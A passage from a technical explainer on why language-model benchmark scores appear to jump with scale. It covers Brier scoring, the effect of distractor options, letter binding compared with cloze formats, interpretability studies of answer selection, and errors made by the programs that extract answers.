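| 20 billion | 57.5 | 100 |
| 100 billion | 75 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 100 |

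Once the probability of the correct letter starts to rise on a question, it rises at the same rate in both cases. In the bunched case, the scoring rule turns a small change in probability into a very large change in score. Between 10 and 20 billion parameters, the probability of the correct letter on a typical question that flips from wrong to right goes from about 33% to 40%, while accuracy rises by 75 points.

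Many margins would also cross zero together if the models suddenly learned to connect answers to letters, or acquired a reasoning skill that most of the questions need. To distinguish these cases from a gradual change that happens to be similar across questions, a researcher has to look at the probabilities, not just the accuracy curve.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is a common way to do that. For one question it is

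Brier = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the options, *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives option *i* as a share of the total for all the options, and *yᵢ* is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. With four options, a model that is certain and right scores 0, one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, and one that is certain and wrong scores 2.

The Brier score changes little when a model's top choice switches narrowly from wrong to right. Suppose a model gives the correct option 34%, one wrong option 36% and the other two 15% each. Its Brier score is 0.61 and its accuracy on the question is 0. If the top two percentages are swapped, the Brier score improves only to 0.57, while accuracy rises to 1.

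Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied the Brier score to LaMDA, a Google model family whose BIG-bench outputs were public. They chose tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared under the new score. This is their most relevant test for MMLU, because it uses multiple-choice questions and leaves the models' outputs unchanged. But Berti and colleagues count only three tasks on which changing the metric removed a jump, and they point out that on a task about Swahili proverbs, LaMDA showed no jump even under the original metric. Gopher, one of the best-known examples of a jump on MMLU, was not open to outside researchers at the time.

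### How wrong options break the link with scale

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that using a continuous score such as the Brier score does not make results predictable again, so harsh scoring is not the whole problem. They tested five openly released model families, including models at successive points in their training, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, among them ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. For each question, they followed the steps that turn the model's probabilities into a score.

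Suppose the correct answer to a question is B. A smaller model gives B a probability of 3% and each other letter 1%, with the rest going to other tokens. A larger model gives B 30%, A 40%, and C and D 1% each.

| Step | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of B | −3.51 | −1.20 |
| Probability of B among all tokens | 3% | 30% |
| B's share of the four letters' total | 50% | 42% |
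| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is much better by the first two measures but worse by the last three, because those three also depend on the probability of A.

To see how often this matters, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each question's score and training compute within a model family. The correlation is 1 if the score rises with every increase in compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting the log-probability to a probability didn't change this, because the models stay in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the available options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Using the Brier score left the share almost the same, and using accuracy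 reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

The largest loss therefore came when the wrong options were brought in, before any answer was marked right or wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues give the example of a four-option question on which the correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. A forecast of the correct option's probability is enough to predict a right answer only if that probability is above one half.

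Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy may change or stay the same, depending on whether either option's probability was close to the correct option's. These effects do not cancel out as random errors around an average would, so a forecaster needs to know how much probability each wrong option will get on each question.

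Such forecasts might be possible, because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues left open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends accurately.

Their results are stronger evidence about predictability than about sharpness. A low correlation on individual questions means that scores on those questions do not follow compute closely, which can happen whether the average jumps or climbs steadily. Some correlations may also be low because the models were close to guessing, since the largest had only 13 billion parameters. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a continuous score is enough to restore predictability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*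 (2025), which analyzed existing data on how task scores relate to scale, found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

### Jumps that remain under a continuous score

Right-or-wrong marking cannot explain a jump in a score that gives credit for every small gain in probability. Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which Wei and colleagues found sharp rises despite partial credit: an arithmetic task, questions about the periodic table, phonetic transcription, and translation between French and English.

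The translation example is weaker than it looks. A well-known report of the jump used BLEU, which compares short sequences of words in the model's translation with those in a reference. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that it can also change abruptly. With the usual settings, a three-word sentence scores zero even against an identical reference, because it has no four-word sequence.

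Wu and Lo provide a better test, using 56 models and a simplified Brier score. They argued that the ordinary Brier score favors some ways of dividing probability among the wrong options over others without good reason. Their version is −(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the correct option's share of the probability, so higher is better. With this version, scores rose smoothly on the Persian question-answering task but still rose sharply on BIG-bench arithmetic and MMLU. Judging from the graphs, the scoring rule therefore seems to explain the jump on the Persian task but not the other two.

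Another possibility is that training has an uncertain outcome. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. In their MMLU experiment, as Berti and colleagues describe it, Zhao's team took two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained 80 copies with different seeds on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions.

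The copies tended to fall into two groups, one that largely failed and one that succeeded. The chance of landing in the successful group rose gradually with scale. Developers usually train one model of each size, so their graph can jump because the smaller models landed in the failing group and the next model landed in the successful one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues still found two groups when they measured loss instead of accuracy, and the separation was statistically significant when practice questions made up 10% or 20% of the training data.

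On this account, the gap between two particular models is real, but the model size at which it appears depends partly on chance. The experiment retrained only parts of small models, so it does not show how often full training runs of large models split in this way.

Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment that mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. The models' knowledge of the biographies rose abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. Both changes were visible in the loss on held-out text, a continuous measure. This is good evidence that factual learning can have a threshold, although the biographies were far more uniform than the contents of MMLU.

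*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It leaves open which of the others reflect a change in how the model works. A jump in the Brier score does not settle this for MMLU, because the score would improve just as abruptly whether the model suddenly learned the subject or suddenly learned to connect its answers to letters.

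### What a smooth score shows about ability

A continuous score can improve steadily while accuracy stays flat, even if the smaller models are not acquiring the ability. Suppose a model gives A 70% and the other letters 10% each, whatever the question. If the correct letters are evenly spread, its average Brier score is 1.02. A larger model that gives every letter 25%, whatever the question, scores 0.75. Lower Brier scores are better, so this is a considerable improvement, even though neither model has any knowledge of the subject and both have chance accuracy.

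The probability of the correct letter among all tokens can mislead in a similar way. As a model learns that a letter should follow "Answer:", all four letters become more probable, so the correct letter's log-probability rises even without any gain in knowledge.

Subtracting the average log-probability of all four letters from the log-probability of the correct letter avoids both problems. If each letter is correct equally often, this difference averages zero for any model that ignores the questions, however strongly it prefers one letter. In the hypothetical family with a preference for A, the average would start rising as soon as the models gained evidence, well before any answers changed. A positive average is therefore a sign of some real knowledge, though a model can have such knowledge and still answer most questions wrong.

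Whether that knowledge is useful depends on how people use the model. Someone who reads only the first answer to a sum gains little from a model that gets four digits out of five right. A model with an exact-match rate of 3% would produce the correct sum at least once in 100 independent attempts about 95% of the time, but that helps only users who can recognise it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues more generally that usefulness can be a highly non-linear function of capability, so the shape of a metric's curve need not match the practical value of the improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also accepted that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no studies on whether human judgements of quality have thresholds of their own.

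Forecasters can also use a continuous score to help predict how larger models will perform. In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models as a main reason to care about emergence. A smooth Brier score helps with this extrapolation only if a forecaster can convert it back into accuracy. The wrong options make that conversion unreliable for individual questions, but it may be easier for whole tests, since Wu and Lo found an almost linear relation between accuracy and their version of the Brier score. They estimated that relation from models below the emergence point and used it to forecast the accuracy of larger ones.

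## Knowing the answer and naming its letter

To get a letter-format question right, a model has to work out which option is correct and then give that option's label. Researchers call the second step symbol binding, or letter binding when the labels are letters. A model that cannot do the second step scores at chance whatever it knows. If only the larger models in a family can do it, scores may jump at the same model size on every letter-format test.

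A model that fails at binding often favours one letter. Suppose a model answers "A" on 90% of questions regardless of their content, and on the other 10% gives its real choice, which is right 70% of the time. If the correct letters are evenly spread, it scores

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 70% = 29.5%.

The 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher scored 29.5% on MMLU. The match is a coincidence, but it shows how little a score near chance says about knowledge.

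Sorting the questions by their correct letter exposes a letter preference, because a model that always answers "A" gets every A question right and every other question wrong. Asking each question four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, is a stricter check. A model that always picks the same letter then scores exactly 25%. Gu and colleagues considered rotating the options in OLMES but decided that the gain in robustness was too small to justify the extra computation, since the correct answers are already spread roughly evenly across the letters. An even spread keeps a letter preference from raising a model's score, but the preference still hides some of what the model knows.

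### The same models in both formats

As noted earlier, the weakest eight of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested beat chance on ARC-Challenge only with cloze. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but parameter count does not decide which format suits a model. StableLM2-1.6B scored 50.6% with letters, which beat its own cloze score, while six models of about 7 billion parameters did better with cloze. (By its average over all ten tests, StableLM2 belongs to the weakest eight, so the description of that group has at least one exception.)

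Two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, are the same size but were trained differently. Each version's better MMLU score was 40.5% for the original, using the cloze format, and 54.4% for the April 2024 version, using letters. The institute reported a 24-point improvement on MMLU for the newer version. The gap between these better scores is only 14 points, so around 10 of the 24 seem to come from the older version's trouble with letters.

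The newer version went through the change during training. When answering with letters, it stayed at chance on MMLU's validation questions until about 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already above chance and useful for tracking progress. The letter score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. Developers therefore often use cloze to compare models early in training, as *FineWeb2* (2025) did in developing its web-text collection.

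The cloze format understates what strong models know. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze, so it made nearly five times as many errors with cloze on the same questions. Under the OLMES standard, testers run both formats and keep each model's better score.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU, once by the letter of the answer and once by its text. Comparing the two scores can show how much of a jump disappears when a test avoids letters.

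| Parameters | Scored by letter (%) | Scored by answer text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 27 |
| 7 billion | 26 | 32 |
| 70 billion | 68 | 65 |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some knowledge that its letter score did not reflect. But its text score was only 7 points above chance, and the gain from 7 to 70 billion parameters shrinks only from 42 points to 33 when answers are scored by text instead of by letter. On these figures, letter binding accounts for the flat start and perhaps a fifth of the rise. The share could be larger, because scoring by text has faults that may also understate the smaller model's knowledge.

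### What the cloze format misses

Every extra token in an answer multiplies its probability by a number below one, so a plain comparison of probabilities favours short answers. Length normalisation is the usual correction. Gu and colleagues compared four rules. One leaves the log-probability as it is, and two divide it by the number of tokens or the number of characters. The fourth, called PMI (pointwise mutual information), subtracts the log-probability the answer would have had with no question in front of it:

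PMI score = ln p(answer | question) − ln p(answer | "Answer:").

The choice of rule can change the model's answer. In a made-up question, the right answer is "whirlpool bath" and a wrong option is "bathtub". The model gives "whirlpool bath" a log-probability of −7 after the question and −16 without it, and gives "bathtub" −4 after the question and −9 without it.

| Rule | "bathtub" | "whirlpool bath" | Choice |
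|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.0 | −7.0 | bathtub |
| Per token (2 and 3 tokens) | −2.0 | −2.3 | bathtub |
| Per character (8 and 15, with the leading space) | −0.50 | −0.47 | whirlpool bath |
| PMI | 5.0 | 9.0 | whirlpool bath |

PMI helps most when the right answer is an unusual phrase, and OLMES uses it for ARC-Challenge. For MMLU and HellaSwag, OLMES uses the per-character rule. On HellaSwag, that rule was the best of the four for all 15 models. On average across the models, the rule OLMES prescribes for a test scored within about one point of each model's best rule, a much smaller difference than the 25 points between formats for Llama3-70B.

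Correcting for answer length doesn't help with questions that need their options listed. Cloze scores also depend on how natural an answer's wording is, which is only partly a matter of knowledge. *Arabic Stable LM* (Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues, 2024) uses cloze for an Arabic version of MMLU because letter scores can change with the order of the options and the symbols that label them. In its results, the Jais family improves very smoothly with size, scoring 35.7%, 37.5%, 39.0%, 40.7% and 41.9% at five sizes from 590 million to 13 billion parameters. But the 9-billion-parameter SILMA, which the paper describes as having remarkable results on other Arabic tests, scored 30.8%, below the smallest Jais model. Cloze curves may therefore be smooth partly because the format responds weakly to what stronger models can do.

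### Copying a colour

Each format tests knowledge together with something else, so a test that needs no knowledge is useful. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) builds one from facts about the typical colours of things. The prompt states the answer, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and then lists yellow and three other colours with labels. The model only has to find yellow in the list and give its label.

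The test has 105 questions, and each prompt begins with three solved examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues put the correct colour in each of the four positions and used three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 and the unusual Q/Z/R/X), which makes 1,260 prompts. Every model named the correct colour every time when the prompt had no list, so a mistake in the labelled version has to come from the format.

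Wiegreffe and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models from the OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Many had perfect or near-perfect scores on the colour task but scored far lower on HellaSwag and MMLU, so their errors on those tests were mostly about content. Most of the models handled all three sets of labels. The researchers chose three models for closer study because these did well enough on all the tasks, and the smallest was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

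Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar test on Chinchilla models, which had to pick the option matching a random token named in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model beat chance, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models did not. They suspected that the rarity of multiple-choice questions in the training text explained this result more than any inherent difficulty of the task.

A colour test also gives a rough value for *b*, the share of known answers that a model labels correctly in the formula accuracy = ¼ + ¾ · *k* · *b*. On this test *k* is 1, because the model knows every answer. A model that scores 55% on the colours has *b* = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.4. If it scores 34% on MMLU, then *k* · *b* = 0.12 and *k* = 0.3, more than twice the knowledge that the MMLU score alone suggests. The estimate assumes that labelling a long legal option is as easy as labelling the word "yellow",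 so the true *b* on MMLU may be lower and the true *k* higher. The method also fails for a model that scores at chance on the colours, because *b* is then zero and any *k* fits.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested successive training checkpoints of the OLMo 7B base model. Accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while the model still did badly on harder tests. At OLMo's usual batch size of roughly 4 million tokens a step, that is about 320 to 400 billion tokens, close to when the April 2024 version began to beat chance on MMLU with letters. The two models are sister releases, so this agreement is decent evidence that poor letter binding held the MMLU score down.

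Accuracy rose more abruptly than the margin by which the model favoured the correct letter. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model already ranked the correct letter first, but the margin was small and kept growing through later training. Because the colour questions are so alike, their margins probably cross zero at nearly the same time, like those of the bunched questions in the previous section's hypothetical family.

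### Where the letter comes from

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching to find out which layers determine the letter the model chooses. They ran the model on a question with the correct option at A, then on the same question with the correct option at B. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced the model's internal state at the last position, after one chosen layer, with the state from the second run. If the model then answered B, the inserted state carried the choice of letter.

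In the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B, replacing the state after layer 24 of 32 switched the answer, but replacing it after any early layer did not. One attention head in layer 24 produced most of the effect. Later layers, mainly 26 and 29, raised the chosen letter's probability. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads contributed noticeably. Layer 24 had the same role on HellaSwag, although the model was much less accurate there.

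With labels such as Q/Z/R/X, the model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the real labels only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. This may explain why some models handle ordinary letters but fail with unusual ones.

Lieberum and colleagues had earlier found heads in Chinchilla that attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and copy it. They traced most of the direct effect favouring the correct letter to 45 components, including 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads. These heads seemed to use a feature meaning roughly "the nth item in a list", but this feature only partly explained their behaviour when the labels were random letters.

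So letter binding depends on a small part of the model, and the same part is used on tests with very different content. If that part develops late in training, or only in the larger models of a family, scores on many letter-format tests should rise together. This mechanism makes the compliance explanation plausible, though both teams mainly studied models that could already answer well in this format.

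### Deciding first, binding later

If knowing the answer and naming its letter are separate steps, it should be possible to find a point where a model has done the first but not the second. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for that point in two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They used ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and a version of the colour task that says "this object" instead of naming corn or a banana, so that a model can't use what it knows about those objects.

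They mainly used probes, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's internal state. At the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer", a probe on the middle layers could usually predict which option the model would choose. Just before the answer itself, probes could predict the choice only from the later layers.

Wong and colleagues then shuffled the labels and left the options in place, so that the second option might be labeled D. The probes could still identify the winning option's position at the line break but not its new letter, whereas just before the answer they could identify the letter but no longer the position. The models apparently selected "the second option" first and converted it to "D" just before answering.

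A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also patched the winner's signal from one prompt into another. This had almost no effect on the answer at the line break, but a large effect at the opening bracket just before the letter. In another test, they patched a simpler signal, "this option is correct", from the end of each option. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the original answer's score is fully restored, the effect was between 0.38 and 0.87 when they matched options by label, and between −0.28 and 0.05 when they matched them by content. The signal must therefore be tied to the label in some way while the model is still reading the list, which is earlier than in a strict two-step account.

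Both models can match answers to their letters, so the study shows that the two steps are separate in models that succeed at both. Testing a model that scores at chance when answering with letters would be more useful for explaining jumps. If a probe found the right option in that model's middle layers, it would be direct evidence that the model has the answer but cannot name its letter.

### How small a model can be and still bind letters

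Some recent small models still show the old kind of jump. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) reports MMLU scores for SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face, with no solved examples in the prompt. The scores are 24.3% at 135 million parameters, 25.5% at 360 million and 48.4% at 1.7 billion, while the family's cloze scores on HellaSwag and ARC rise steadily.

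Letter binding also depends on the amount of training, so chance-level scores from the smaller models don't show that it needs more than 360 million parameters. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose above 25% on MMLU with letters only after 6 trillion training tokens, while its cloze score appeared to level off. If training had stopped at 5 trillion tokens, all three model sizes would have been at chance. Bochkov trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on just 100 billion tokens, and it reached 57.8% on HellaSwag with cloze but stayed near chance on MMLU.

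SmolLM2 needed about 15 times as many training tokens as OLMo-7B to score above chance. It needed only about 3.5 times as much compute, roughly 6 × 10²² FLOPs against 1.7 × 10²² by the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*. The two models were trained on different data, so these figures don't define a general threshold, but they suggest that longer training can compensate for a model's small size.

The results for individual models in the 2026 comparison by Lee and colleagues support this. Even the smallest base model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 51.3% on MMLU with letters and 33.6% with cloze. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 62.8% with letters and 33.7% with cloze. Qwen3's developers trained the models on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs for the 0.6B model. That is ten times the training compute of the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher, for a model with a twelfth of the parameters.

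Binding can still be fragile at this size. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.3% on MMLU with letters when the prompt contained only the question, but 33.4% with five solved examples, which usually help. The instruction-tuned version scored 45.8% and 47.3%, respectively, so instruction tuning seems to add about 4 points without examples and 14 with them. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also found that, with five examples, instruction tuning raised letter scores a lot in small models with limited training, but hardly at all in those trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

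Developers now train models directly to name the letter of an answer. The Gamayun team generated about 380,000 multiple-choice items from documents the model had already seen in training, so that the items would teach the format but add little new knowledge. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that replied with a correct paragraph when the prompt asked for a letter. Its developers added exercises that name one of the listed options and ask only for its label. The model's error was partly a failure to follow instructions, and a program that compares letter probabilities might have given it a much higher score.

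### When a model that can bind still fails

On HellaSwag, the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested scored on average only about half as high when answering by letter as they did with cloze scoring. Trouble matching answers to letters can't be the reason, since most of the models did well on MMLU when answering by letter. The five Qwen3 base models allow a comparison across sizes.

| Parameters | MMLU, letters (%) | MMLU, cloze (%) | HellaSwag, letters (%) | HellaSwag, letters, one solved example (%) | HellaSwag, cloze (%) |
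|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 51.3 | 33.6 | 29.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 62.9 | 37.1 | 29.0 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| 4 billion | 72.6 | 40.7 | 57.1 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| 8 billion | 76.0 | 42.5 | 29.2 | 84.5 | 75.8 |
| 14 billion | 79.5 | 43.3 | 36.1 | 89.9 | 78.9 |

MMLU scores rise with model size in both formats without a jump. On HellaSwag with letters and no solved example, scores appear to cross a threshold at 4 billion parameters but fall back almost to chance at 8 billion. With one solved example, they rise steadily with model size. One example also raises the score of a much larger model, the 24-billion-parameter base version of Mistral Small, from 25.2% to 74.6%.

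The prompt is probably the problem. It gives an unfinished passage, four lettered endings and then the word "Completion:", with no indication to a base model that a letter should follow. Lee and colleagues conclude that cloze suits HellaSwag because the task is to continue text. Cloze does work better for most of their models, but the three largest Qwen3 base models do better with letters when the prompt includes one example.

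Their cloze scores on question-answering tests need the same caution. The cloze prompt for MMLU is the bare question, with no "Answer:" after it, and the scoring divides by the number of tokens, which was never the best rule for MMLU in tests by Gu and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one solved example raises the cloze score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 31.1% to 70.8%. With ten examples, the same model's gap between formats on MMLU narrows from 33 points to 22. The prompts therefore account for part of the average gap of 23.5 points on MMLU.

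### Whether naming the letter is part of the ability

One objection is that choosing among listed options is a real ability that a test score should include. Medical licensing exams, for example, score people on the boxes they mark, with no adjustment for what they might have said aloud. Comparing options can also be part of the reasoning. Many MMLU questions ask which of several statements is best, and cloze scoring doesn't let a model read the statements side by side and weigh them against each other. On this view, Llama3-70B's true score is 93.7%, and the 69.0% is an artefact.

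That seems right for strong models but is much less convincing for models that score at chance. Early copies of OLMo 7B couldn't give the label of a colour that the prompt had just stated, so their letter scores on law or medicine questions don't measure what they know about either subject. Models can also learn the missing skill with little training, and fine-tuning on similar questions can remove most of the difference between formats.

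A score jump caused by letter binding, the ability to match an answer to its letter, is a real gain if the model will be used to pick from lists, because the smaller model would have failed at that task. The jump isn't evidence that large models suddenly acquire knowledge.

A high score for choosing the right letter can also overstate knowledge. Lee and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models scored well after researchers had removed part or all of the question, leaving only clues in the options. When a model learns to read the list of options, it can start using such clues at the same time as it starts naming the answers it knows, and both raise its accuracy.

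## Following the instruction and producing a readable answer

When a program marks written replies, as it usually does with instruction-tuned models, a model can lose a point without choosing a wrong option. If the program counts unreadable replies as wrong,

score = valid-answer rate × accuracy on valid answers,

where the valid-answer rate is the share of questions on which the program can read the reply as one of the options.

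Suppose two models in the same family each get 55% of their valid answers right, but the smaller gives a valid answer to 40% of the questions and the larger to 95%. Their scores are 0.40 × 55% = 22% and 0.95 × 55% = 52%. On a graph, the family's performance seems to jump from about chance to twice that, although the two models are equally accurate when the program can read their answers.

Testers don't all treat unreadable replies in the same way. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, records them separately from wrong answers but counts both as incorrect. *ABCD* (2026) replaces them with a random answer, and *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out. On a test with four options, the two imaginary models would get these scores:

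| Unreadable replies | Smaller model (%) | Larger model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 22.0 | 52.3 | 30.3 |
| Replaced by a random answer | 37.0 | 53.5 | 16.5 |
| Left out | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 |

Leaving out unreadable replies can inflate a model's accuracy, because the questions that get readable replies may be easier than the rest. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and a model would get 80% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half right, or 55% overall. If its readable replies all come from the easy half, its measured accuracy is 80%, 25 points too high.

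Without assuming anything about the unreadable replies, we can only give a range for each model's accuracy. If every reply were readable, the smaller model's accuracy would be between 22% (all the unreadable replies are wrong) and 82% (all are right), and the larger model's would be between 52% and 57%. Narrowing the smaller model's range requires a person or another model that can read more of the replies.

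### How a reply becomes unreadable

Replies to the earlier question about Earth's core, where the right answer is (B) iron, can go wrong in several ways.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No choice | "The core has several layers." |
| Several choices | "It could be B or C." |
| Refusal | "I'm unable to answer that." |
| Extra text | "A is too light, so it must be B", which a program that takes the first letter reads as A |
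| Wrong label style | "The second one", or just "iron" |
| Truncated reasoning | The reply reaches the length limit before it gets to a choice |

Programs usually try several rules in order, from strict to lenient. The standard program for MMLU-Pro, as *ABCD* describes it, looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both fail, it takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. The pronoun "I" is such a letter, so on a ten-option question the program would read the refusal in the table as choosing option I. A lenient rule like this raises the valid-answer rate and lowers the accuracy on valid answers, because it counts some responses that didn't choose an option.

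Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, measured how often three widely used marking programs find the same answer as a human reader. On questions with lettered options, the programs did so 61% to 85% of the time when the prompt told the model how to phrase its final answer, and 59% to 78% of the time on new tasks without that instruction. They gave the correct mark more often, 78% to 87% of the time on the new tasks, because a wrong answer that a program misreads is usually still marked wrong. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2%, depending on the program.

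Whether an unreadable reply should score zero depends partly on what the test is for. Yu and colleagues think it unreasonable to count an irrelevant reply as an error, because the test is meant to measure knowledge and reasoning, not just whether a model follows instructions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* also does not count unreadable replies as errors, and excludes them from accuracy. Its program could read 98.7% of a sample of 500 replies, and the failures were contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition. The paper excludes these replies because it considers them genuine faults of the models, but that seems a better reason to count them as wrong.

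### Valid-answer rates at different sizes

These failures can only produce a jump if they become much rarer at some model size. In some families they do. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 instruction-tuned models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and their choice, and recorded how often a program could find it. Subtracting the failures from 100% gives the share of replies with an answer the program could find:

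| Model | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 87.8 | 92.9 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| EuroLLM, 1.7 billion | 5.9 | 33.7 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 91.0 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 99.1 | 100.0 |
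| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 99.9 | 100.0 |

SmolLM2 and EuroLLM both show a sharp threshold, but at different sizes. Even the smallest Qwen3 model follows the format reliably, and in the Llama-3 family the 3-billion-parameter model does worse than the 1-billion-parameter model. So the threshold depends on how developers trained each family, and there is no general size at which models start to give readable answers.

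The small EuroLLM's poor formatting pushed its MMLU score far below chance, but the formatting hid hardly any knowledge. In the study, a larger language model also read every reply and judged whether it was correct, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 97.5% of the time. The program could find no answer in 94.1% of the small model's MMLU replies, and replies that were correct but unreadable to the program made up 24.6% of the total. The small model was therefore right in about 24.6 / 94.1 = 26% of its unreadable replies, which is almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

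If unreadable replies count as wrong, the score of a model that can't follow the format falls towards 0%. In other graphs, a flat stretch at exactly the chance level of 25% therefore needs another explanation, such as a preference for one letter or a coincidence like the 22% in the example above.

A program can also find the final answer but fail to match it to the key, for instance when the reply ends with "iron" and the key is "B". The table above counts such replies as readable, so it overstates the valid-answer rate. For several models, these matching failures hurt scores far more than failures to find the answer. The next table gives their average effect on six multiple-choice tests, compared with the judge's verdicts.

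| Model | No answer found (points) | Answer wrongly matched (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion parameters | −2.6 | +1.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | −8.5 | −4.6 | −13.1 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | −0.9 | −22.3 | −23.3 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.0 | −20.8 | −20.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −0.6 | −6.3 | −7.0 |
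| Qwen3, 14 billion | −0.7 | −18.6 | −19.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 |

The one gain comes from replies that the program marked right and the judge marked wrong. The program can create a jump between some model sizes and hide progress between others. In the Llama-3 family, it increases the gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters by about 22 points. In the Qwen3 family, it increases the gain from 0.6 to 4 billion by nearly 18 points, but reduces the gain from 4 to 32 billion by almost 21.

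Longer replies can also be cut off before they reach an answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the program found no answer in 22.3% of replies from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and 51.1% from the 32-billion-parameter version, most likely because the larger model was still reasoning when it reached the limit. On the much easier MMLU questions, the program found no answer in less than 2% of replies from either version.

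Replacing the program with a small model removes most of these errors. The team trained a model with 210 million parameters only to decide whether a reply matches the reference answer. It agreed with the larger judge on 98.5% of MMLU replies and 98.6% of TruthfulQA replies, compared with 88.1% and 92.5% for the program. It takes more compute than a phrase search, but far less than a large judge.

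### The first token and the written answer

If testers compare the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token instead of reading replies, every question gets a choice, so the valid-answer rate is 100%. But as the earlier "Zygote" example showed, the most probable letter may not be what the model would write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) adds that even when the reply does start with that letter, it may only be a word, like the "A" in "A common view is".

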